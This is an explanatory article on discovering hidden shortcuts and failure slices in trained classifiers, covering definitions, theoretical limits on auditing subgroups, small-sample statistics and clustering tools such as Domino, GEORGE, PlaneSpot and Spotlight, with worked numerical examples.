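# Discovering unknown spurious features and failure slices in trained models

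## What a hidden shortcut is and how one is looked for

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, into categories. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on examples labelled with the correct answers, without specifying which properties of the input it should use. A network trained on photographs of cows may learn to detect the shape of a cow, but it may also learn to detect grass, because most photographed cows stand on it. The two rules give the same answer on most photographs. Researchers call the grass rule a shortcut. Shortcut discovery is the search for such rules in a trained network without knowing in advance what they might be. Slice discovery, a related field, is the search for kinds of input on which a trained network fails.

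Much of this work concerns image classifiers, but more general models also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which process both images and text, on 124 misleading patterns and found that even state-of-the-art models often relied on them.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data without a meaningful connection to the task. This definition is close to the one Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues give in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In their example, the task is to judge a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand, and the spurious feature is a hospital tag on the image. The tag has no clinical bearing on age, but it will predict the label if it appears mostly on children's X-rays.

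A shortcut is a spurious feature that the target model (the trained model under examination) uses in its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but the first has an advantage for anyone searching for shortcuts because it doesn't require that anyone has already seen the model fail. Some researchers call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

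Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Steinmann and colleagues also point out that what counts as spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

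No program can tell from the data alone whether a feature is spurious, and researchers do not agree on what the term means. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers to find out what is considered wrong with such correlations in each. In 126 papers the problem is that the correlation fails to carry over to new data; in 104, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 80, that it does social or ethical harm; and in 53, that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 relied on the causal definition from statistics. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another. For example, a cue that held in every hospital in the world would generalise perfectly and could still have nothing to do with the disease. A discovery tool can at best report that a model relies on some feature, and a person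 who knows the subject has to decide whether that is a fault.

### What a model uses and where it fails

A shortcut is an answer to the question of what a model uses. Where the model fails is a separate question, and its vocabulary is that of slices. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share something, ideally a concept that a person can name, such as "photographs taken at night". An error slice is a slice on which the target model does clearly worse than on comparable data. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, call this a blindspot and define it formally. Given a classifier f and a set D of labelled images, a blindspot is a coherent subset Ψ of D for which

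p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

where p is some measure of performance and D∖Ψ is everything in D outside the subset.

For a slice to count as clearly worse, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires the model's accuracy on it to be more than 10 percentage points lower than on the rest of the data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) instead compares the slice with the whole population. If a slice makes up a share w of the data, its gap from the overall average is (1 − w) times its gap from the rest. The same threshold is therefore harder to meet under the second comparison when the slice is large, but the difference is minor for small slices.

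Researchers also disagree about what makes a slice "coherent". Plumb and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues mean that its members share a concept a person could describe. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also want the members to fail for the same reason. Under either definition, a coherent set of mistakes can mislead. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of images of "zebras with people". An error-finding tool may return only the 10% that the model gets wrong, and anyone who measures accuracy on those images will get 0% and conclude that the model cannot handle zebras with people. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023) for the point that models often do not underperform on the full concept that a discovered slice suggests.

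An error slice can also have causes other than a shortcut. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and sorted the causes into three types: the slice is rare in the training data, the label correlates with another feature that the model has learned to rely on, or the slice has an unusual number of wrong labels. Only the correlation type involves a shortcut. For example, a model may fail on night photographs only because it saw few of them in training. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues add another cause, visual signs too subtle for the model to detect.

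### Why a good test score can miss a shortcut

Developers normally shuffle their data, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts similar, so any coincidental pattern common in one is also common in the other.

In a toy task, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more images with the same layout could not distinguish these rules. Ordinary benchmarks can have the same defect. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors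 and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found a classifier that scored excellently on horses by relying on a source tag in the photographs.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by putting a drain into the chest, and 900 of these X-rays also show the drain. The target model detects only the drain, so it finds 900 of the 1,000 cases, or 90%, but misses all 100 untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Now add 9,000 X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The model is right on all of them, so its overall accuracy is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%.

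At this point slice discovery can still help. All 100 mistakes are on images of a collapsed lung with no drain, a property any radiologist could name. Accuracy is 0% on that slice and 100% everywhere else, so a tool that groups mistakes has a good chance of finding it.

Now suppose the test set did not include the 100 untreated patients, perhaps because the hospital gathered its images on a ward that receives patients only after treatment. The model's accuracy on the remaining 9,900 X-rays is 100%, so there are no errors to cluster, but it still ignores the lung. Someone could detect the shortcut by checking which pixels drove the predictions, or by painting the drain out of an X-ray and seeing the diagnosis disappear.

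The example exaggerates a weakness that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in a real chest X-ray model. Its two halves show two ways a test score can mislead. In one, the test set includes the patients the model fails on, but the average hides those failures. This still happens with recent systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it for whole diagnoses. In the other, the test set lacks such patients. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development and may drop sharply only after deployment.

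Better clustering does not fix this. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) tried Domino, the slice discovery tool of Eyuboglu and colleagues, on data distributed like the training set. Domino found only slices present in that data and missed errors that would appear after a shift in the data. Searching the training data does not help much either, because deep networks often fit it almost perfectly, leaving few errors to find. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* gives this as the reason for searching a separate validation set.

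### Correlated, picked up, harmful

A correlation can look suspicious without being dangerous. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) separates the stages between the two with an example from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Many of its hummingbird pictures include a bird feeder. At this stage the feeder is only *correlated* with the class, since a feeder does not imply a hummingbird. The correlation exists in the photographs regardless of how any model uses it.

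Next, a classifier may *pick up* the feeder and use it as evidence for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues use the term "spurious feature" only for this stage, which most other authors would call a shortcut. The classifier may also have learned to recognize the bird well, since the feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. Relying on context in this way is not always a problem, because people also use context to become more confident.

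The feature becomes *harmful* when it triggers the class by itself, so that a picture of an empty feeder is classified as "hummingbird". Sometimes it even overrides another class that is present, and bees on a feeder are classified as hummingbirds. These errors need not lower test accuracy, because the hummingbird feeder appears only with the hummingbird class in the training images, and a test set drawn in the same way contains hardly any images that would cause them. The drain in the invented example is also harmful, because the model would diagnose a collapsed lung in a patient with a drain and a healthy lung.

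A feature can correlate with a label in a dataset without a trained model using it, and models trained on the same data can use different features. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. To test whether models used such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava edited each one out while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten candidate features, the language model BERT used nine and the related model RoBERTa used six, after training on the same data. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found plausible candidates in the data but none that the model used.

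### Embeddings, attributions and counterfactual images

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input. Inputs the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together, and slice discovery tools commonly look for mistakes whose embeddings are near each other. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, so the embeddings may contain little information about the cause of a failure.

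An *attribution* scores each part of an input by its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. If the heatmap for "collapsed lung" is brightest over the drain, that strongly suggests the model relies on the drain. But each heatmap covers only one input, and heatmaps for inputs without the shortcut may look sensible.

A *counterfactual image* is an image edited as little as possible to change the target model's prediction. Comparing it with the original shows what the prediction depended on. If a smile detector's prediction flips when only a watermark fades, the prediction depended on the watermark.

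### What "unknown" means

In this literature, a shortcut is unknown when the searcher has no group labels and does not suspect any particular feature. A group label records an example's class and whether a particular feature is present. Given a yes/no column for drains, anyone could compute the detection rate for each group and find 100% in one and 0% in another. But someone has to think of recording drains first. Plumb and colleagues object to methods that depend on such records because collecting the relevant ones requires a developer to anticipate every kind of systematic error.

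Not knowing which feature to suspect is a separate difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag, but nothing has prompted the engineer to think about tags. Checking would be much easier if the engineer already suspected the tag, because they could pick out the X-rays that have it and look at those. In experiments with planted faults, the experimenter knows the fault, so "unknown" means unknown to the tool or to the person using it.

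Tools that drop both requirements usually get candidate features from another source. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has one model write captions for a set of images, then checks which of the things mentioned appear more or less often among the images that the target model ranks highest for a query. No one has to name a suspected feature in advance, but the method can only find features that the captions mention.

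The table sets out the kinds of evidence that researchers collect about a target model, and the kinds they collect about the tools themselves.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About a model** | | | |
| Errors | What the model's mistakes have in common | Needs mistakes in the data | Eyuboglu and colleagues |
| Attributions | Which parts of an input drove a prediction | Gives a location, and a person must interpret it | Lapuschkin and colleagues |
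| Internals | Which features inside the network feed a class | A person must still recognise the feature | Neuhaus and colleagues |
| Interventions | Whether the prediction changes with the feature | The edit may change other things too | Ravuru and Srivastava |
| Verbal hypotheses | A suspect in words, ready for testing | Reaches only what the describing model mentions | Parent and colleagues |
| **About the tools** | | | |
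| Theory | What a given kind of data can settle at all | Holds only under its assumptions | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Planted faults | How often a tool recovers a known answer | Natural faults may be harder to find | Plumb and colleagues |
| User studies | Whether people draw correct conclusions | Depends on the participants and the task | Johnson and colleagues |
| Case reports | How someone found a real shortcut | Leaves out the shortcuts that nobody found | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |

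## Theory: what a search for failing subgroups can guarantee

Some limits on shortcut and slice discovery apply to every tool. The most basic is that labelled examples alone do not determine which of two predictive features is spurious.

### Which of two features is the spurious one?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small example, retold here with handwritten digits. Each image has one of two shapes, one of two colours and a yes/no label, and half the images come from each of two sites. In the pooled data, the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time and with the colour 85% of the time. At least two processes could have produced these percentages. In a "shape world", the shape determines the label apart from some noise, and the colour merely tracks the label, more closely at one site than at the other. In a "colour world", shape and colour swap roles.

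| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, both worlds | 75% | 85% |
| Shape world, site A | 75% | 80% |
| Shape world, site B | 75% | 90% |
| Colour world, site A | 80% | 85% |
| Colour world, site B | 70% | 85% |

After pooling, each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell the worlds apart, however many images it has. If each image's site was recorded, the trustworthy feature is easy to identify, because it is the only one that agrees with the label equally often at both sites.

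A target model that predicts from colour is right on 94% of the images where shape and colour point to the same label, and on 65% of those where they conflict. A good slice discovery tool could find the conflict slice, but the slice looks the same in both worlds. In the shape world the errors come from a shortcut, while in the colour world the model is using the right feature and the errors are noise.

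Lin and colleagues take the trustworthy features to be the direct causes of the label. They prove that for any pooled distribution of the kind they study, some other division into causal and spurious features generates exactly the same data. Methods that seem to work without site labels therefore rely on a hidden assumption. One such method, EIIL, infers the groups from a first model's behaviour. It reached 67% test accuracy on digits when shape was the stable feature, but only 18% when colour was. A method given the true groups scored 66% and 85% in the same two cases.

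The way out is extra information Z about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. Write X_v for the causal features, Y for the label, ρ(Z) for any sorting of the examples into environments by Z, and H(Y | ·) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed things are known. Lin and colleagues give two conditions:

1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the causal features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
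2. For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ gives H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, for a constant C > 0. Every spurious feature has to change its relation to the label somewhere.

Under some technical assumptions (for example, that each feature carries information the others lack), these conditions are enough for their method to identify the causal features, and the method fails if either condition is violated. The searcher cannot construct Z from the labelled examples themselves, because an environment that encodes the label violates condition 1. But Z need not include the spurious feature. In a test on detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, where the spurious feature was gender, ordinary training gave 48% accuracy in the worst test environment. Using seven other annotations as Z, including youth and eyeglasses, raised that to 67%, though using a single annotation brought no gain.

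For an auditor, the obvious candidates for Z are the hospital, the scanner and the date. Having several hospitals is not enough if they all behave alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separation parameter, γ, to measure how far the spurious features shift between environments. When γ is zero, the causal part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. In one structured setting, the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. The paper also constructs cases in which exhaustive search finds the causal part, but any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem assumed to be computationally hard.

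### Auditing a large class of subgroups

Finding where a model fails is easier in one respect, because the labels show which predictions are wrong, but there are many subgroups to check. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, so checking either attribute alone finds nothing wrong, even though the classifier accepts no black women. With 30 yes/no attributes, there are about a billion full combinations to check. The main obstacle is computing time rather than data, because the sample needed to estimate all the rates (weighted by group size) grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

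Kearns and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a well-studied problem called weak agnostic learning. In this problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of permitted rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the algorithm must return a rule that also does better than a coin flip, though possibly by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels exactly.

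Suppose a classifier accepts half the population overall, but accepts 80% of a subgroup that makes up 20% of the population. The rule "members are accepted, others are rejected" then predicts the classifier's decisions 62% of the time. An algorithm that finds rules like this also finds subgroups like this, and vice versa. The same argument applies to false positives if the auditor keeps only the examples whose true label is "no". A subgroup with an unusual false positive rate is effectively an error slice.

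Theorists believe agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes such as conjunctions ("over 60 and female and diabetic") or one side of a straight boundary. Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, under standard assumptions there are data distributions on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

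It also has a useful side: wherever a learner for the class does work, it can serve as an auditor. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, build one. A predictor f is multiaccurate for a class C of test functions if, for every c in C,

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α,

where y(x) is the true label and α a small tolerance. If c equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the left side is the average overprediction in that group multiplied by the group's share of the population. The auditor computes the residual f(x) − y(x) on a labelled sample and trains a simple model, such as a regression or a small decision tree, to predict it. If the simple model succeeds, its output shows where f goes wrong. Kim and colleagues prove that if the learner can agnostically learn C, alternating between audits and corrections ends after a bounded number of rounds with a predictor that is multiaccurate for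 all of C.

They tried this on a network that classified faces by gender with 98.4% accuracy on its own test set. On a set balanced by gender and skin type, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men. The auditor had 855 labelled faces and no information about skin colour. In the first round, the three test images it scored highest were all of women. After one correction, the highest-scoring images were all of dark-skinned women.

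*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration. In every group in the class, about 70% of the members who receive a score of 0.7 should have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. A lender who gives everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repayment violates this standard if the class contains the group of well-qualified applicants, because the score is right on average but too low for them. Achieving multicalibration is again as hard as weak agnostic learning, and is feasible when a weak agnostic learner exists.

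### How small a slice a test set can support

Even with unlimited computing time, a small slice may contain too few examples to judge. For example, a slice that makes up 1% of a 5,000-image test set has 50 images. Suppose the model is right on 90% of images overall and 80% of the slice. If the slice were no different from the rest, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. The 10-point drop is about 2.4 standard errors, which would normally count as significant.

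But a discovery tool checks many slices. By an exact binomial count, about 25 of 1,000 ordinary slices of this size would show 80% accuracy or worse by luck. For 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% error allowance by 1,000, so the fall has to exceed 3.9 standard errors. The normal approximation behind these figures is too lenient for so few images. (*Chiseling* (2025), on choosing subgroups in clinical trials, gives a similar warning about extremely small subgroups.) By the exact count, a slice would need 16 errors in its 50 images to pass the corrected test, and a slice with a true accuracy of 80% has only about a 3% chance of producing that many. For an 80% chance of detection, it would need roughly 230 images, which means a test set of about 23,000.

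Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, which is stricter than many developers need. Slice Finder, a tool by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, limits the proportion of false alarms instead. It works on tables, where a slice is a combination of column values such as "country = Germany and education = Bachelors". It begins with slices defined by one value and adds further conditions only to those that have not already qualified as problematic. A slice S has to pass two tests against the rest of the data, S′. A t-test (in Welch's version, which allows for unequal sizes and variances) checks whether the difference in average loss could be chance. The effect size checks whether it is large enough to matter:

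φ = √2 × (loss on S − loss on S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′),

where σ² is the variance of the individual losses. In their main experiments Chung and colleagues required φ to be at least 0.4. Counting each error as a loss of 1, the slice of 50 images above has a φ of about 0.28 and would fail before any question of significance arose.

Slice Finder controls false discoveries with a procedure called α-investing. The search starts with a set amount of permitted error. Each test uses some of it, and each significant slice restores some. This keeps the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries below a chosen level α. Unlike Bonferroni, the procedure does not require the number of tests in advance, so it suits a user who keeps adjusting the search. Slice Finder tests large slices with few conditions first, on the assumption that most true problems are there, so by design it favours large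 slices over rare ones.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate two uses of such tests. *Flagging* a group means reporting that the model does badly on it, and an auditor can accept a few mistaken flags. *Certifying* a group means guaranteeing a limit on how badly the model does, and the limits should hold for all groups at once. Their method resamples the held-out data many times and records the largest deviation across all groups, so it works even for infinitely many overlapping groups. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and checked 58 combinations of race, gender and age in data on 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, with the expected share of false flags held at 10%. The certified limits become loose for small groups, so the arithmetic above still applies.

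### Why a slice needs fresh data

Corrections for multiple testing assume that the candidate groups are defined by something other than the model's mistakes. Kearns and colleagues point out that otherwise anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The zebra example from Plumb and colleagues shows 0% accuracy for the same reason, since the tool chose those images because the model misclassified them. The model's true accuracy on zebras with people is 90%, so it would classify about 180 of 200 new photos correctly.

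A milder form of the effect appears whenever a tool ranks candidate slices by error. Among 1,000 independent slices of 50 images, all with a true accuracy of 90%, the worst will typically have a measured accuracy of about 74%. On new images from that slice, accuracy will be about 90%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same difficulty using an auditor who sees the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The predictor may have overlooked something about these people, or they may have been lucky. Their paper therefore considers only groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. For slice discovery, this means turning the reported images into a membership rule that does not mention errors, and applying the rule to images that were not used in the search.

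The simplest way to get such images is to split the test set, using one half for the search and the other for checking. According to *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), splitting needs no assumptions but may reduce discovery power, because each half is smaller. In the running example, only 25 of the slice's images are left for the check, and a fall of 10 points is 1.7 standard errors. If the search selects only five candidate slices to check, the threshold drops from 3.9 to 2.3 standard errors, but the fall is still too small to reach it.

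Collecting new images works better, which is a strong practical reason to want slices that a person can name. People can photograph more examples of a slice described as "zebras with people", but not of one known only as "cluster 17". With 200 new photographs, the standard error drops to 2.1 points. A true fall of 10 points would then be 4.7 standard errors, enough to pass even the correction for 1,000 candidates.

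### Kinder data than the worst case

The hardness results apply to worst-case data, and real data may be easier to audit, as Kearns and colleagues point out. Using plain regression as the auditor, they found subgroup violations by standard learning methods on real data. On a crime dataset, they could audit groups defined over 18 protected attributes.

Theorists have tried to establish how favourable the data must be for an efficient audit. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) assumes that the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and that each group is a halfspace, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, an algorithm can audit in polynomial time to any fixed precision. Such a group always contains half the population, so this result has little bearing on rare slices.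 For boundaries anywhere else, the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, under an assumption that underlies much of modern cryptography. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) then showed that even centred boundaries become hard if the required precision increases slowly with the number of features.

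Photographs and X-rays are not Gaussian, and "zebras with people" is unlikely to be a halfspace, so we can't use these theorems to predict how hard a typical search will be. That has to be measured in experiments, preferably ones with known faults. Any failing group that a search finds can be checked on fresh data, but an empty result is harder to interpret. Hsu and colleagues note that the regression auditors used in practice have no guarantee, so an empty result may mean only that the regression missed the group.

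## Evidence from errors: clustering mistakes into slices

The obvious place to look for a failing group is the list of inputs that the target model gets wrong. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car detector that performs badly on vintage cars. Its list of errors includes every vintage car it misses, but also blurred, cropped and mislabelled photographs unrelated to vintage cars.

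Sorting the list by severity doesn't separate them. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined a language model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and ranked its mistakes by loss, a number that is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The model had classified almost all the top-ranked reviews correctly, but their labels were wrong. For example, a complaint about a worthless CD was attached to a rating of four or five stars.

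Most slice discovery tools instead look for mistakes that resemble each other, and follow roughly the same recipe:

1. Turn each example into an embedding.
2. Optionally, compress the embedding to fewer numbers.
3. Group examples that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
4. Rank the groups so that a person sees the worst ones first.

The third step is the hardest because ordinary clustering ignores errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each example's loss to its embedding before clustering often fails to isolate the errors, probably because the embedding's other numbers, which may run into the hundreds, outweigh the loss.

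### Domino

Domino, a tool developed by Eyuboglu and colleagues, begins with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, placing a photograph close to a sentence that describes it. Domino uses only the target model's predictions, so it also works on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. CLIP is likely to represent specialised images poorly, so for chest X-rays the researchers trained a similar network on 89,651 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

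Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution around a centre. Each slice also has its own frequencies for the true labels and for the target model's predictions. Domino looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

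where Sⱼ is the j-th slice and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, label and prediction of example i. The weight γ controls how much errors count relative to appearance. At γ = 0 the formula describes ordinary clustering by appearance. A large γ gathers examples with the same kind of error, even if they look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise users to lower it when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the target model does no worse on them than elsewhere.

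### One clustering step by hand

Suppose six X-rays from the chest-drain example are all of patients with a collapsed lung, and the embedding is a single number that increases with the visibility of the drain. The fit starts with two slices of equal weight, each with a standard deviation of 1. Slice A is centred at 0 and slice B at 2. The target model classifies 80% of slice A's members and 10% of slice B's as healthy. The first half of the step computes how strongly each X-ray belongs to each slice.

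| X-ray | Embedding | Model's prediction | Share in A, appearance only (γ = 0) | Share in A, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | healthy (wrong) | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | healthy (wrong) | 73% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.2 | healthy (wrong) | 40% | 84% |
| 4 | 1.2 | collapsed (right) | 40% | 13% |
| 5 | 2.0 | collapsed (right) | 12% | 3% |
| 6 | 2.5 | collapsed (right) | 5% | 1% |

For X-ray 3, the bell curves of A and B have relative heights of 0.487 and 0.726 at 1.2, so appearance alone slightly favours B. Multiplying each height by that slice's probability of the prediction "healthy" gives 0.487 × 0.8 = 0.389 for A and 0.726 × 0.1 = 0.073 for B. A's share is then 0.389 / (0.389 + 0.073), or 84%. The true label is the same for all six X-rays, so it cancels out.

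The second half of the step updates the slices using these shares as weights. The centre of A moves to 0.59, and its proportion of "healthy" predictions rises to 94%. The centre of B moves to 1.86, and its proportion moves to 7%. Domino repeats both halves until the slices stop changing.

X-rays 3 and 4 have the same embedding, but they are now mostly in different slices because the model got one right and the other wrong. Separating X-rays this way forms an error slice, but it also makes A's error rate higher than the rate on new X-rays that look like its members, which is the selection effect described in the previous section. At γ = 10, errors alone would determine the slices in this example, and even a misclassified X-ray with an embedding of 2.5 would go to A. With 128 numbers per embedding, appearance has much more influence, so the same γ is less extreme.

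Domino ranks the slices by the sum of the absolute differences between each slice's label frequencies and its prediction frequencies. Slice A scores about 1.9 out of a possible 2, and slice B about 0.14. A slice made up of equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms would score zero, because the two sets of frequencies would match, even though every prediction in it was wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each slice almost entirely from one type of outcome, such as "collapsed, called healthy". It fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest differences.

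Finally, Domino chooses a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the slice's image embeddings and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves what is unusual about the slice within that class. It then returns the candidate phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated candidates by having a language model fill in templates such as "a photo of a [blank] woman", and kept 10,000 of them. Domino always returns the highest-scoring candidate, so a description can look convincing even when the right phrase is not on the list.

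### Clustering inside each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which came before Domino. GEORGE clusters the target model's own embeddings, taken from the layer just before the output. It clusters each class separately, so it may split "benign lesion" into several groups but never mixes benign with malignant. In its basic form, it ignores errors while clustering and measures the model's performance on each cluster afterwards.

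Sohoni and colleagues argue that this should work because the target model's prediction depends only on the embedding. If two subgroups of a class had identical distributions of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the subgroups are at least partly separated in the embedding space, and a larger gap means more separation. The argument does not apply to embeddings from another network such as CLIP, where two subgroups may overlap even though the target model treats them differently. It also doesn't guarantee that a clustering algorithm will find the boundary between the subgroups.

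Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subgroups on which the model performed poorly. GEORGE therefore compresses the embeddings with UMAP and chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then repeats the clustering with more clusters to find small groups that the first pass missed, and discards the extra clusters that appear spurious.

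Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on photographs of skin lesions, where 48% of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them very easy to classify. GEORGE separated images with and without a patch. In 70% of runs it also found a subgroup the researchers had not specified, a patch-free cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one) was 0.957 overall, but 0.922 for the patch-free group and 0.875 for the biopsy group, whose lesions doctors had also found difficult.

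PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also works within one class and uses the target model's own embeddings, but it reduces them to two dimensions with scvis. Biologists developed scvis to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups in high-dimensional data. PlaneSpot rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the three coordinates. This resembles the approach that failed for Eyuboglu and colleagues, but here the embedding contributes only two coordinates, so it is less likely to outweigh the confidence term.

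PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. One of 200 images with 30 errors scores 4.5, and one of 4 images with 4 errors scores 4. The rule favours clusters that have a high error rate and are reasonably large, so it should rank tiny clusters of chance errors lower.

### Moving a spotlight over the errors

GEORGE and PlaneSpot divide up a whole class, including the parts where the model does well. Spotlight searches only for a region of high loss. For an example with embedding xᵢ, it computes a weight

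kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The total weight Σkᵢ must stay above a minimum S, or the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst example. The search begins with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and gradually allows it to contract. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses it has already covered and searches again.

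d'Eon and colleagues tried values of S between 0.1% and 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights were too selective to show a common theme and the largest were too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

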